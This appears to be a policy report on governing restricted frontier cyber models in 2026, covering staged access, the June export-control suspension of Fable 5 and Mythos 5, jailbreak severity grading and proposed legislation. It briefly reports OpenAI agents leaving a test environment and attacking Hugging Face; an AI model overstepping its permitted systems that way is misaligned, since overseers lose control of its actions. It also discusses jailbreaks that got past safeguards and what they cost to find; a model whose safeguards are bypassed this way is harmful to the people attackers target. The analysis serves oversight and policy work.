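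When a security company uses a restricted model on a hospital's behalf, the hospital doesn't have to manage the model itself, but the company becomes a more valuable target. If the company can get into 500 hospital networks, so can anyone who takes over its systems. A government that relies on managed services should ask the providers to keep their customers' networks and data separate. It will probably also have to pay for some of the work, since access to a model doesn't help a small hospital pay for a consultant.

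**Open-source maintainers** easily pass the dependence test, since millions of people may depend on a program that two volunteers look after, but they may fail on patching and legal accountability. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits founded Patch the Planet to help such projects fix the flaws found in their code. ITPro reports that more than 30 projects agreed to take part, including curl, Go and Python. A foundation could also sign the access contract on the volunteers' behalf and pay someone to check reports before they reach the volunteers.

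**Independent researchers** can apply for Daybreak Blue if they are at least 18 and have a paid plan and a physical security key. OpenAI does not accept individual applications for Red. In an OpenAI test of advanced requests, such as building exploit chains and getting around login systems, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in Red, completed 95.0%.

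Blue, the lower tier, is still useful for jobs such as analysing malware and checking patches, which that test didn't measure. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had run into frequent refusals on frontier models. But a researcher who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable will get little from Blue. OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, also keep their ordinary safeguards for Blue members, who have to use older models if they want fewer refusals.

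Developers have reason to be cautious about lone researchers, because a criminal can pose as one more easily than as an established company. But banning them completely would lose the help of skilled people who don't want to join a firm. A developer could let a lone researcher use the most permissive model on the developer's own isolated machines, for one named project and a limited time. A university or a software maker that has received good reports from the researcher could vouch for them.

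**Foreign defenders** maintain software used worldwide, so a patch from a German company also protects American users. The June expansion of Glasswing covered more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times report that these included Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly joined too. But when the US government partly lifted its June export controls, it first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Anthropic Gets Govt Approval to Restore Mythos 5 Access*.

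Foreign testers may also have to wait. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House wanted new OpenAI and Anthropic models to go through an American review in September before Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) could test them, because the developers were American. In the spring, OpenAI had given GPT-5.4-Cyber to both the American and British government testers.

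Testing a model first in the US and then in the UK lets the American government see it first, but takes longer. If AISI has to wait for a 30-day US review to finish, the developer must either delay its partners further or give them access before the British results arrive. AISI found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which shows that its results are worth having before a wider release. The two governments could test at the same time and still agree that the US would receive the results first.

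### Evidence for and against the next stage

At some point, the people in charge have to decide whether the first group's experience justifies admitting a larger one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for relying on verifiable evidence over faith in institutions. Applied to access, that means asking for results that someone other than the developer can check:

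| What to check | Supports wider access | Stops it for now |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Current users install fixes about as fast as they confirm serious flaws | The number of unfixed serious flaws keeps growing |
| Accounts | Every active account belongs to an approved person | Someone has got in and the developer can't explain how |
| Monitoring | Testers pretend to misuse the model and the developer notices within hours | The developer learns of real misuse from outsiders |
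| Model behaviour | Agents stay inside permitted systems during long tests | An agent attacks something outside them |
| Need | Qualified applicants can't do their work with existing models | An available model does the same work about as well |

A growing backlog of unfixed flaws is a reason to stop adding people who will mainly look for more, but it may justify admitting more people who will fix them, since partners also use Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release.

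Officials should be careful about treating an early period without leaks as proof that a larger programme would be safe. If 50 partners go two months without a leak, the true risk could still be as high as 5.8% per partner over two months. At that rate, 50 partners would have about a 5% chance of seeing no leaks (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05), and 500 partners would produce about 29 leaks in two months. The calculation assumes that the partners are equally careful and that someone would notice a leak. The possibility of a risk this high is a reason to grow in steps, perhaps to 150 partners and then to 400, with a check after each step.

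A single serious failure can deserve more weight than months without one. By this standard, the April leak was a good reason for Anthropic to stop creating accounts until it knew how the group got in, but not a reason to keep the list at 50 after fixing the problem. OpenAI would have failed two of the checks when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents left their test environment, and Engadget reports that OpenAI took days to discover what they had done.

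The standard also has to stay the same as the launch approaches. On 2 June, Anthropic said that releasing Mythos-level abilities to the public would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Seven days later, it released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic may have decided that blunt safeguards were good enough, since it acknowledged at launch that they blocked some harmless requests and promised to reduce such errors. But it hadn't published a measurable standard beforehand, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had improved or the company had changed its mind about what was enough.

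In August, OpenAI delayed its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that Astra could build working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity and attack well-defended targets from start to finish. When OpenAI released the model, it kept standard safeguards for ordinary customers and reduced them only for approved organisations in Daybreak Red. By December, it was still working on extending the reduced safeguards to Blue members.

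## Suspending access and restoring it

The US government has once forced frontier models off the market. On 12 June 2026, an export order led Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 less than three weeks later, after tightening one filter and making several promises to the government.

### From launch to shutdown

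Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, the version without cyber safeguards. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", someone who gets a request past the classifiers may still reach only harmless material.

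The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic found that Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks in tests where nobody tried to evade the classifiers. An outside tester sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of the requests.

Amazon's researchers then found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber skills of all frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*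 (2026).

Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. The two sides also disagree about whether officials could reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An official told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said its executives were in touch within 15 minutes.

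At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to notify one company that it needs a licence for a named export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

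Access came back in stages:

- 14 June: Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington to meet officials.
- 16 June: The talks reached an impasse, with the controls still in place.
- 18 June: Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal.
- 26 June: Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports. Fable 5 stayed blocked.
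- 30 June: Lutnick lifted the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again.

### Why a rule about foreign nationals shut out everyone

American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Lutnick applied this to people who only send requests to a hosted model, although it is doubtful that the law allows this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule covered people who were neither citizens nor lawful residents of the US. A French engineer could not use Fable 5 in Paris or while visiting California.

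A company that sells access to a model usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and rough location. None of these shows nationality, and one business account may cover thousands of employees. Anthropic said it could not reliably check nationality in real time. It could have asked users to declare that they were American, but if one million people had done so and one in a thousand had lied, it would have been serving 1,000 foreign nationals without a licence. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

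Mythos 5 should have been easier to keep running because Anthropic knew which organisations used it, but those organisations also employ foreigners. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick dealt with this by listing approved organisations in an annex and extending the permission to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. If he had written the first letter this way, many American defenders could have kept Mythos 5 throughout. It would not have kept Fable 5 available, because that model was for the general public, who cannot be covered by a list of approved organisations.

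### How serious the jailbreak was

The administration said the jailbreak gave people access to dangerous cyber capabilities. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that when officials told Amodei about the jailbreak, he called it minor and refused to fix it. A senior official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

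Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other models could also find. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. When the company later tested other models on the cases in Amazon's report, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which Anthropic had not mentioned on 12 June. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

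Anthropic had an interest in that result, but an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, agreed with it. Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper and concluded that the researchers had got only ordinary defensive help from the model. Anthropic gave her the paper, though she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that no developer could remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing software. Dozens of other security specialists called in an open letter for an end to the controls, but by her account they had not read Amazon's paper.

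Officials could fairly answer that Amazon's examples might have been too easy to show everything the method could do. Trying the method on hacking tasks that Mythos 5 can complete and older models can't would have tested this. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, and the government has published no evidence that it did. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is describing CAISI's view accurately, the case for suspending Fable 5 was weak.

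The jailbreak was an even weaker reason to suspend Mythos 5, whose users already had the abilities that Fable 5's filters block. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials separately suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this suspicion in its talks with the company about the jailbreak and the controls.

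Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had pushed for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, which the administration approved, and then added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. The order therefore dealt with two problems, and a better filter on Fable 5 could solve only one of them.

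### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic now sorts jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers, but only for requests in the safety margin or, at worst, ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classes all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June as minor.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it also began drafting a way to score severity on four criteria. Applied to the June jailbreak, they give roughly this result:

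| Criterion | A high score means | The June jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do much more than with existing tools | Low, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | The same method works for many kinds of attack | Low on the public evidence |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes only one or two tries | Probably low, since Moussouris describes several manual steps |
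| Discoverability | The method is widely known | Unclear; Amazon found it within two days of launch |

The draft treats a jailbreak as severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or greatly reduces the skill, time or resources an attacker needs, according to SecurityBrief UK. This avoids the mistake of simply adding up the scores. If each criterion ran from 0 to 3, a famous, easy and broad jailbreak that gives users nothing new would score 9, while a secret, difficult and narrow one that lets an expert attack a power grid might score 4.

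The same jailbreak's score can change as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A model that found it before it became public would have helped attackers a great deal, but ordinary scanners find it today. Graders therefore have to record which other tools they compared a jailbreak with and the date of the comparison.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks, modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Developers still have a reason to grade jailbreaks of their own models leniently, so a government would want an outside tester to repeat the scoring.

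The cost of breaking a model's safeguards is a useful second measure because independent testers can estimate it the same way for every model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compared four leading models in July. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but they broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

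That test came after Anthropic had tightened Fable 5's safeguards, so it doesn't establish how strong they were in June. But it shows that a government that suspends one model over a jailbreak may leave other models in use with much weaker safeguards. The suspension can still be reasonable if those models are less dangerous once jailbroken. An administration official told Axios in June that no other company's model surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

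### What changed before access returned

Anthropic kept the same underlying model and changed what surrounded it:

- It trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.
- It promised government testers earlier access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
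- It offered staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It began setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, and a programme through which outsiders could submit them.

A filter that blocks 99% of attempts can still let a persistent attacker through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and repeated attempts are easier to notice. A government that sets a condition for restoring access should still ask how often a persistent attacker succeeds, as well as how often the filter blocks a single request.

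With the new reporting programme, the next warning might not depend on a chance remark on a phone call to reach the government. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a secrecy agreement and can also report it to other developers. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

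Only the classifier dealt with the flaw Amazon had found. Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw, linked the end of the controls to broader commitments by Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists these commitments as finding and addressing security risks, working with the government on protocols for these and future models, and reporting malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke the commitments or if circumstances changed.

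The promises about future models may well be useful, but they did not make Fable 5 safer on 1 July. Anthropic has not said when the classifier was ready, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shutdown was spent on repairs and how much on bargaining.

### What customers lost

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, though for some that was a large step down. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, sued the government on 23 June. It claimed in its lawsuit that it had lost the tool at the centre of its development work, and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Any competitor that relied on Fable 5 lost it on the same evening, so Legion would have fallen behind mainly against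 companies that used another developer's models.

Anthropic had included Fable 5 in its paid plans at no extra cost from 9 to 22 June, but subscribers could use it for less than four of those 14 days. When it returned, they got another week and could use up to half of their usage limits on it. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Mythos 5 to its foreign Glasswing partners and some American ones.

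The disruption to users continued after the shutdown because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris objected to "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders", and she may be right that some defenders lost more from the classifier than an attacker would have gained from the jailbreak.

For users as a whole, though, a tighter filter is far less disruptive than a shutdown. Suppose people start 10 million Fable sessions a day and the new filter wrongly interrupts an extra 1% of them, or 100,000 a day. An 18-day shutdown would stop 180 million sessions, and the filter would take nearly five years to interrupt that many.

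### Steps short of a shutdown

A government or developer has several smaller options, and it can combine them:

| Step | Who or what it affects | When it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten a filter | Requests that resemble the jailbreak | Attackers can easily vary the method |
| Block one use | Everyone who uses the model for that work | Attackers can disguise the work as something else |
| Remove one group | Known accounts or organisations | The developer can't tell who belongs to the group |
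| Admit only vetted customers | The general public | Attackers have stolen a vetted customer's account |
| Suspend the model | Everyone | Users already have what they need, or someone has copied the weights |

Tightening a filter is the most precise step, but training and testing a new one takes time. Blocking a whole use is less precise but can be quicker. Anthropic could have sent all work on computer code to Opus 4.8, as it already did with cyber requests, until the new classifier was ready. Programmers, including those at Legion, would have lost Fable 5, but people using it to analyse contracts or financial data could have carried on. Testers would first have had to check that the jailbreak couldn't also get around the broader block.

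A few weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Fortune that it quickly did so. Nobody else lost access. Lutnick's order of 12 June also targeted a group, foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't identify which users were foreign nationals. Before ordering a developer to exclude a group, officials should ask how the developer would identify its members and how long that would take.

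Officials could also have suspended only Fable 5, the public version. If they feared that strangers would use the jailbreak, this would have addressed that risk while letting the known users of Mythos 5 keep looking for flaws. They could have removed any Mythos users they distrusted without suspending access for the rest.

### When to suspend and when to restore

Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask how he had made the decision. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contains twelve questions. Several of them would also serve as tests before a suspension:

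1. How much harm could someone do with what the jailbreak unlocks? Poor safeguards on a weak model rarely justify a shutdown.
2. Does the method work for many kinds of attack or only one? A filter can often deal with a narrow flaw, but a universal jailbreak may leave no safe way to keep the model public.
3. Can attackers do the same with other models that they can easily get? If so, suspending one model protects very few people.
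4. Would a smaller step work, and has the developer had a fair chance to take it? A refusal to act makes compulsion more reasonable, but it doesn't make the flaw any more dangerous.
5. What would end the suspension, and who decides? The developer should know both on the day it receives the order.

On the public evidence, the June suspension failed the first three tests. Whether it passed the fourth depends on whose account of 12 June is right. The government did not meet the fifth, because Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice".

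Officials won't always have time to answer these questions before they act. If a universal jailbreak had been spreading on 12 June, attackers could have used it over the weekend to collect exploits that nobody could take back. A very short suspension can therefore be sensible even when the evidence is incomplete. Three days would probably be enough to test the method on other models and on harder tasks, and the suspension could then lapse unless the results were bad. Anthropic said on the evening of 12 June that other public models could do the same things, but the controls on Fable 5 lasted another 18 days.

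Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials at first insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, which no developer could have provided. The government eventually accepted a filter that stops one bypass method nearly every time. It could have set that standard at the start, along with a requirement that an independent tester confirm the result and a limit on how many harmless requests the new filter may block.

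Access can also return in stages, as it did in June, when approved organisations got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5. That order makes sense if officials are mainly worried about unknown users, because they can check a list of organisations while the developer works on the public safeguards. But each stage needs its own condition and date. The foreign partners still waiting for Mythos 5 on 30 June had been given no condition or date, even though the export controls that had cut them off no longer applied.

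## Making decisions consistent and open to challenge

A government decides consistently when it treats similar cases alike, for reasons others can check. It can treat two models differently if it can point to a relevant difference, such as stronger safeguards on one of them.

It is hard to tell whether American decisions in 2026 met this standard. In late April the White House opposed giving Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations, while anyone could use GPT-5.5, which British testers had found comparable. There may have been a good reason to treat the models differently, since GPT-5.5 refused to write exploits for ordinary customers and Glasswing partners faced no such block. But the reported objections were about misuse and computing power, and no official published a comparison of the two models.

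A short written record of each decision would let officials compare it with earlier ones. The record would list the version tested, which models officials compared it with and when, the smaller steps they considered, and the evidence that would change their minds. For the next decision, officials would start from the most similar earlier one and explain any difference. They should also be free to admit that an earlier decision was wrong, so that they don't repeat a mistake to stay consistent.

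### What export law allows

The June order against Anthropic most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The act allows is-informed letters about activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, and public rules often followed. But Commerce had never used one to bar every foreign national from a product previously free of export controls.

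Using a hosted model may not be an export, mainly because the weights stay on the server. A customer in Paris who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer. Commerce treated this kind of remote use as a service in cloud computing guidance going back to 2009. The House of Representatives passed bills in 2024 and January 2026 to bring remote access to controlled items under the export law, which suggests many members thought the law didn't already cover it.

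The government could argue that a model's answers are themselves exports. If a model sends a foreign user a working method of breaking into a network, that answer might contain controlled technology. This argument would support requiring a licence for dangerous answers, but it is a weak reason to require one for help with a contract or a recipe. To justify covering both, officials would have to argue that nobody can reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which is a claim about how well the safeguards work.

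Export law also gives the government no direct power over Americans using a model in the United States. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality in June, the letter would have left Fable 5 open to every American, including criminals.

Export orders are hard to challenge in court because the 2018 act exempts most decisions under it from the usual law on reviewing agency action. A company can still argue that an official exceeded the act or violated the Constitution. The lawsuit that Legion, the legal software company, filed in June might have tested such arguments, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may have little left to decide.

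### Free speech and the need for Congress

American courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that blocks speech before it happens. Whether this protection extends to AI models is unsettled. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text people produce with it, but not the weights. An algorithm can communicate an idea to other researchers, while weights are mostly for a computer to run.

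The closest precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s, when export rules required a licence. A federal court held in 1996 that his source code was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court later withdrew that opinion, so the case is not binding. It also concerned a researcher publishing his own code, which is quite different from a company selling access to a service.

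Even if a court decided that releasing a model is speech, the government could probably still require approval. Mark and Scher think courts would treat limits on open release or hosted access as an administrative prior restraint, which is lawful with the right procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, with prompt access to a court. Courts may be more lenient if an access rule concerns a model's capabilities rather than the opinions in its output. An order with no end date and no stated reason would still be hard to defend in court.

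By contrast, a ban on publishing AI research would face a much harder test. The government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm to public safety. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI chose to withhold cryptographic weaknesses and keep their methods secret, but a government that tried to force an unwilling researcher to do the same might well lose in court.

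Agencies also need a law to act under. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. A president can set up voluntary tests and decide what federal agencies buy, but requiring every developer to get permission before selling a model to Americans would almost certainly need a new statute. Mark and Scher add that agencies normally make rules far more slowly than AI develops. Congress would have to let an agency update its technical thresholds quickly, while setting the power's purpose and limits in the law itself.

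### Whether voluntary review is really licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step does. The White House denies that companies need its permission. Both could be right, because a company may be legally free to launch a model and still think doing so is too risky.

The clearest evidence against the licensing argument would be a developer that declined a review, launched anyway and suffered no retaliation, but there is no public example. The June order doesn't prove that officials punish refusal, though, because Anthropic had been working with the government and the order followed a reported jailbreak and suspicions about Chinese access. Every other developer could still see from the order how much the government could do at short notice, with little explanation. The Center for American Progress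 thinks OpenAI also took note of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

An informal system can be worse for a developer than formal licensing, because an applicant who is refused a licence has a decision to appeal. OpenAI had no such decision to appeal in June, because it had agreed to the government's request. It might have argued that officials coerced it, since the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats against private companies to suppress speech. But it would have had to prove a threat and persuade the court that releasing a model is speech.

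Secrecy makes abuse hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or that holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but under the current arrangements the public might not find out if it did.

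The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to create a temporary power over releases, with disclosure, access to courts and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic, which has lost the most from the present system, has also called for a statutory power to block unsafe deployments. Formal rules would suit a large developer like Anthropic better than a small rival, but the power could also keep Anthropic's own products off the market.

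### What can be public

Much of the argument over secrecy treats the rules as one document that officials must either publish or withhold. They contain several kinds of information, which could go to different people:

| Information | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Definition of a covered model, deadlines, factors officials weigh, security requirements, route of appeal | Everyone |
| Reasons for a decision and a summary of the test results | The developer at once; the public after officials remove sensitive details |
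| Test questions and the exact passing score | Testers and a few reviewers with security clearance |
| Intelligence about an applicant or an attack | Cleared officials, congressional committees and, if needed, a judge in private |

Officials could describe the cyber threshold without revealing the test. For example, they could say that a model is covered if it can break into a defended company network without human help. Developers could use that description to plan, and attackers would learn almost nothing from it.

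Publishing criteria has drawbacks. Companies will argue over the wording, and officials may find that last year's definition misses a new danger. Foreign governments would also learn which abilities worry the United States most, though they already learned a good deal from the public announcements about Mythos Preview. Officials can deal with the first two problems by revising the criteria on a fixed schedule and keeping a narrow emergency exception, whose use they would have to explain afterwards.

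It would also help if the government reported how many models it reviewed, how long each review took, and how many proposed partners of each type it cleared or rejected. If it rejected 40 hospitals and no defence contractors, people would know to ask why, even if the partners weren't named.

More of the record can become safe to publish over time. If officials delay access to a model because of a flaw in hospital software, publishing the full reason right away could help attackers. Once hospitals have installed the patch, there is much less reason to keep that explanation secret. A record could therefore include a date when officials will reconsider whether to keep it secret.

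### How the US decides whether to keep a software flaw secret

The US government already has a procedure for a similar choice, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. When an agency discovers a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, the government uses this process to decide whether to report the flaw so that the maker can fix it, or keep it secret for use in spying and law enforcement. "Equities" means the competing interests of the agencies involved. The White House published the charter in November 2017, after years in which outsiders knew little about how the process worked.

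An agency submits the flaw with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The NSA, which acts as secretary, tells the other members within one business day, and they have five business days to respond. If they disagree, they have seven more business days to look for a compromise. If they don't find one, the decision goes to a board drawn from ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, Commerce, State and Defense departments and the CIA. The board decides by majority vote if necessary, and a member that objects can take the dispute to the National Security Council. If the board chooses disclosure, the government aims to tell the maker within seven business days. If it chooses secrecy, it reviews the flaw every year.

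The charter lists questions the board should consider, including how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do, and whether users would install a patch. Other questions cover the flaw's intelligence value, the risk to American companies if its secret use became known, and relations with other countries. The government can publish these questions without revealing any specific flaw.

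Several of these features would suit access decisions. The NSA director only has to consult other officials before making a determination about a model, but in decisions about software flaws, the NSA has to persuade departments that represent banking, business and diplomatic interests. A board of this kind could settle disagreements over a restricted model in about two weeks, well within a 30-day review.

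The process also shows that published criteria aren't enough. Its first unclassified annual figures, for 2023, showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws but not how many it had kept, so outsiders can't work out whether the board favours disclosure. The charter also exempts some flaws that the government obtained under agreements with companies or foreign partners. An agency that wants to avoid the board therefore has a reason to buy flaws on those terms.

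The comparison with government decisions about disclosing software flaws fails mainly because of ownership. The government found or bought the flaw, so no company is waiting to sell it and nobody outside government needs a right of appeal, whereas a restricted model belongs to a developer with customers and investors. Disclosure makes a flaw less useful to attackers as people patch it, while general release of a model gives attackers a tool for finding more flaws. A yearly review would also be far too slow for a model that open rivals may match within months.

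### How drug regulation handles early access

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a problem closer to that of staged access, because people sometimes need a drug before the agency knows whether it is safe and effective. Under expanded access, a patient can take an unapproved drug outside a clinical trial if the illness is serious, no satisfactory alternative exists, and the likely benefit justifies the risk. Early use must not interfere with the trials needed for approval. The manufacturer must also agree, because the FDA can't force it to supply the drug.

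The FDA requires more evidence for access to an unapproved drug when more patients would receive it. A doctor can request the drug for one patient, and in an emergency the FDA can agree by telephone, with the paperwork due within 15 working days. There are separate routes for medium-sized groups and for widespread use, and widespread use normally requires evidence from clinical trials. An ethics board oversees the treatment, and doctors must report serious side effects.

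This translates fairly well to restricted models. A hospital under attack could get a model for a week after a phone call, while a programme for 500 companies would need results from an earlier, smaller group. The rule about not interfering with trials also carries over, in that early access shouldn't take the computing power or staff that testers need to finish their work.

The FDA can also approve a drug on incomplete evidence. Under accelerated approval, it accepts an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and requires the company to confirm later that patients do better. The agency has a separate scheme for some animal drugs, called conditional approval, in which approval lasts one year and can be renewed up to four times while the company gathers evidence.

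Accelerated approval continues until the FDA withdraws it, whereas conditional approval of an animal drug ends unless the agency renews it. Withdrawal can take years. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, got accelerated approval in 2011. Results from a larger trial, reported in 2019, showed that it didn't work. The FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, and the drug left the market in 2023. For a hosted model that stays on sale only because its developer has promised better safeguards, an approval that expires would put more pressure on the developer to deliver them.

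Drugs and models differ in who bears the risk. A dying patient can consent to a dangerous drug and will usually be the one it harms, but when a company gets a restricted model, a leak would mostly harm people who never agreed to the risk. The FDA also doesn't have to worry about patients trying to make a drug more dangerous, whereas attackers use jailbreaks to do that to models.

Evidence about a restricted model also goes out of date sooner than evidence about a drug. A three-year drug trial is still useful when it ends, because a competitor's launch doesn't change how the drug affects the body. After three years, a restricted model would probably be weaker than models anyone can download. Access rules can follow the FDA in requiring more evidence as more people are exposed, but they need a shorter timetable.

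### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to give the government clear power over frontier models. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Democrat Lori Trahan and others. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) the same month. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a draft bill, according to a Reuters report relayed in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

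| | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA | Federal government; extent of its power still under discussion |
| Test | The model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | A serious incident has already occurred | The model is unsafe |
| How long | 45 days at first, then 90 days, renewable | No limit | No published text |
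| Appeal | Hearing at Commerce; court after a final order | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; court petition within 60 days | Federal court |

The FRONTIER Act sets a high threshold. The Secretary would need to find a present or impending risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful oversight; or a model that escapes control. On the public evidence, it would have been hard to show that the June jailbreak of Fable 5 met this test.

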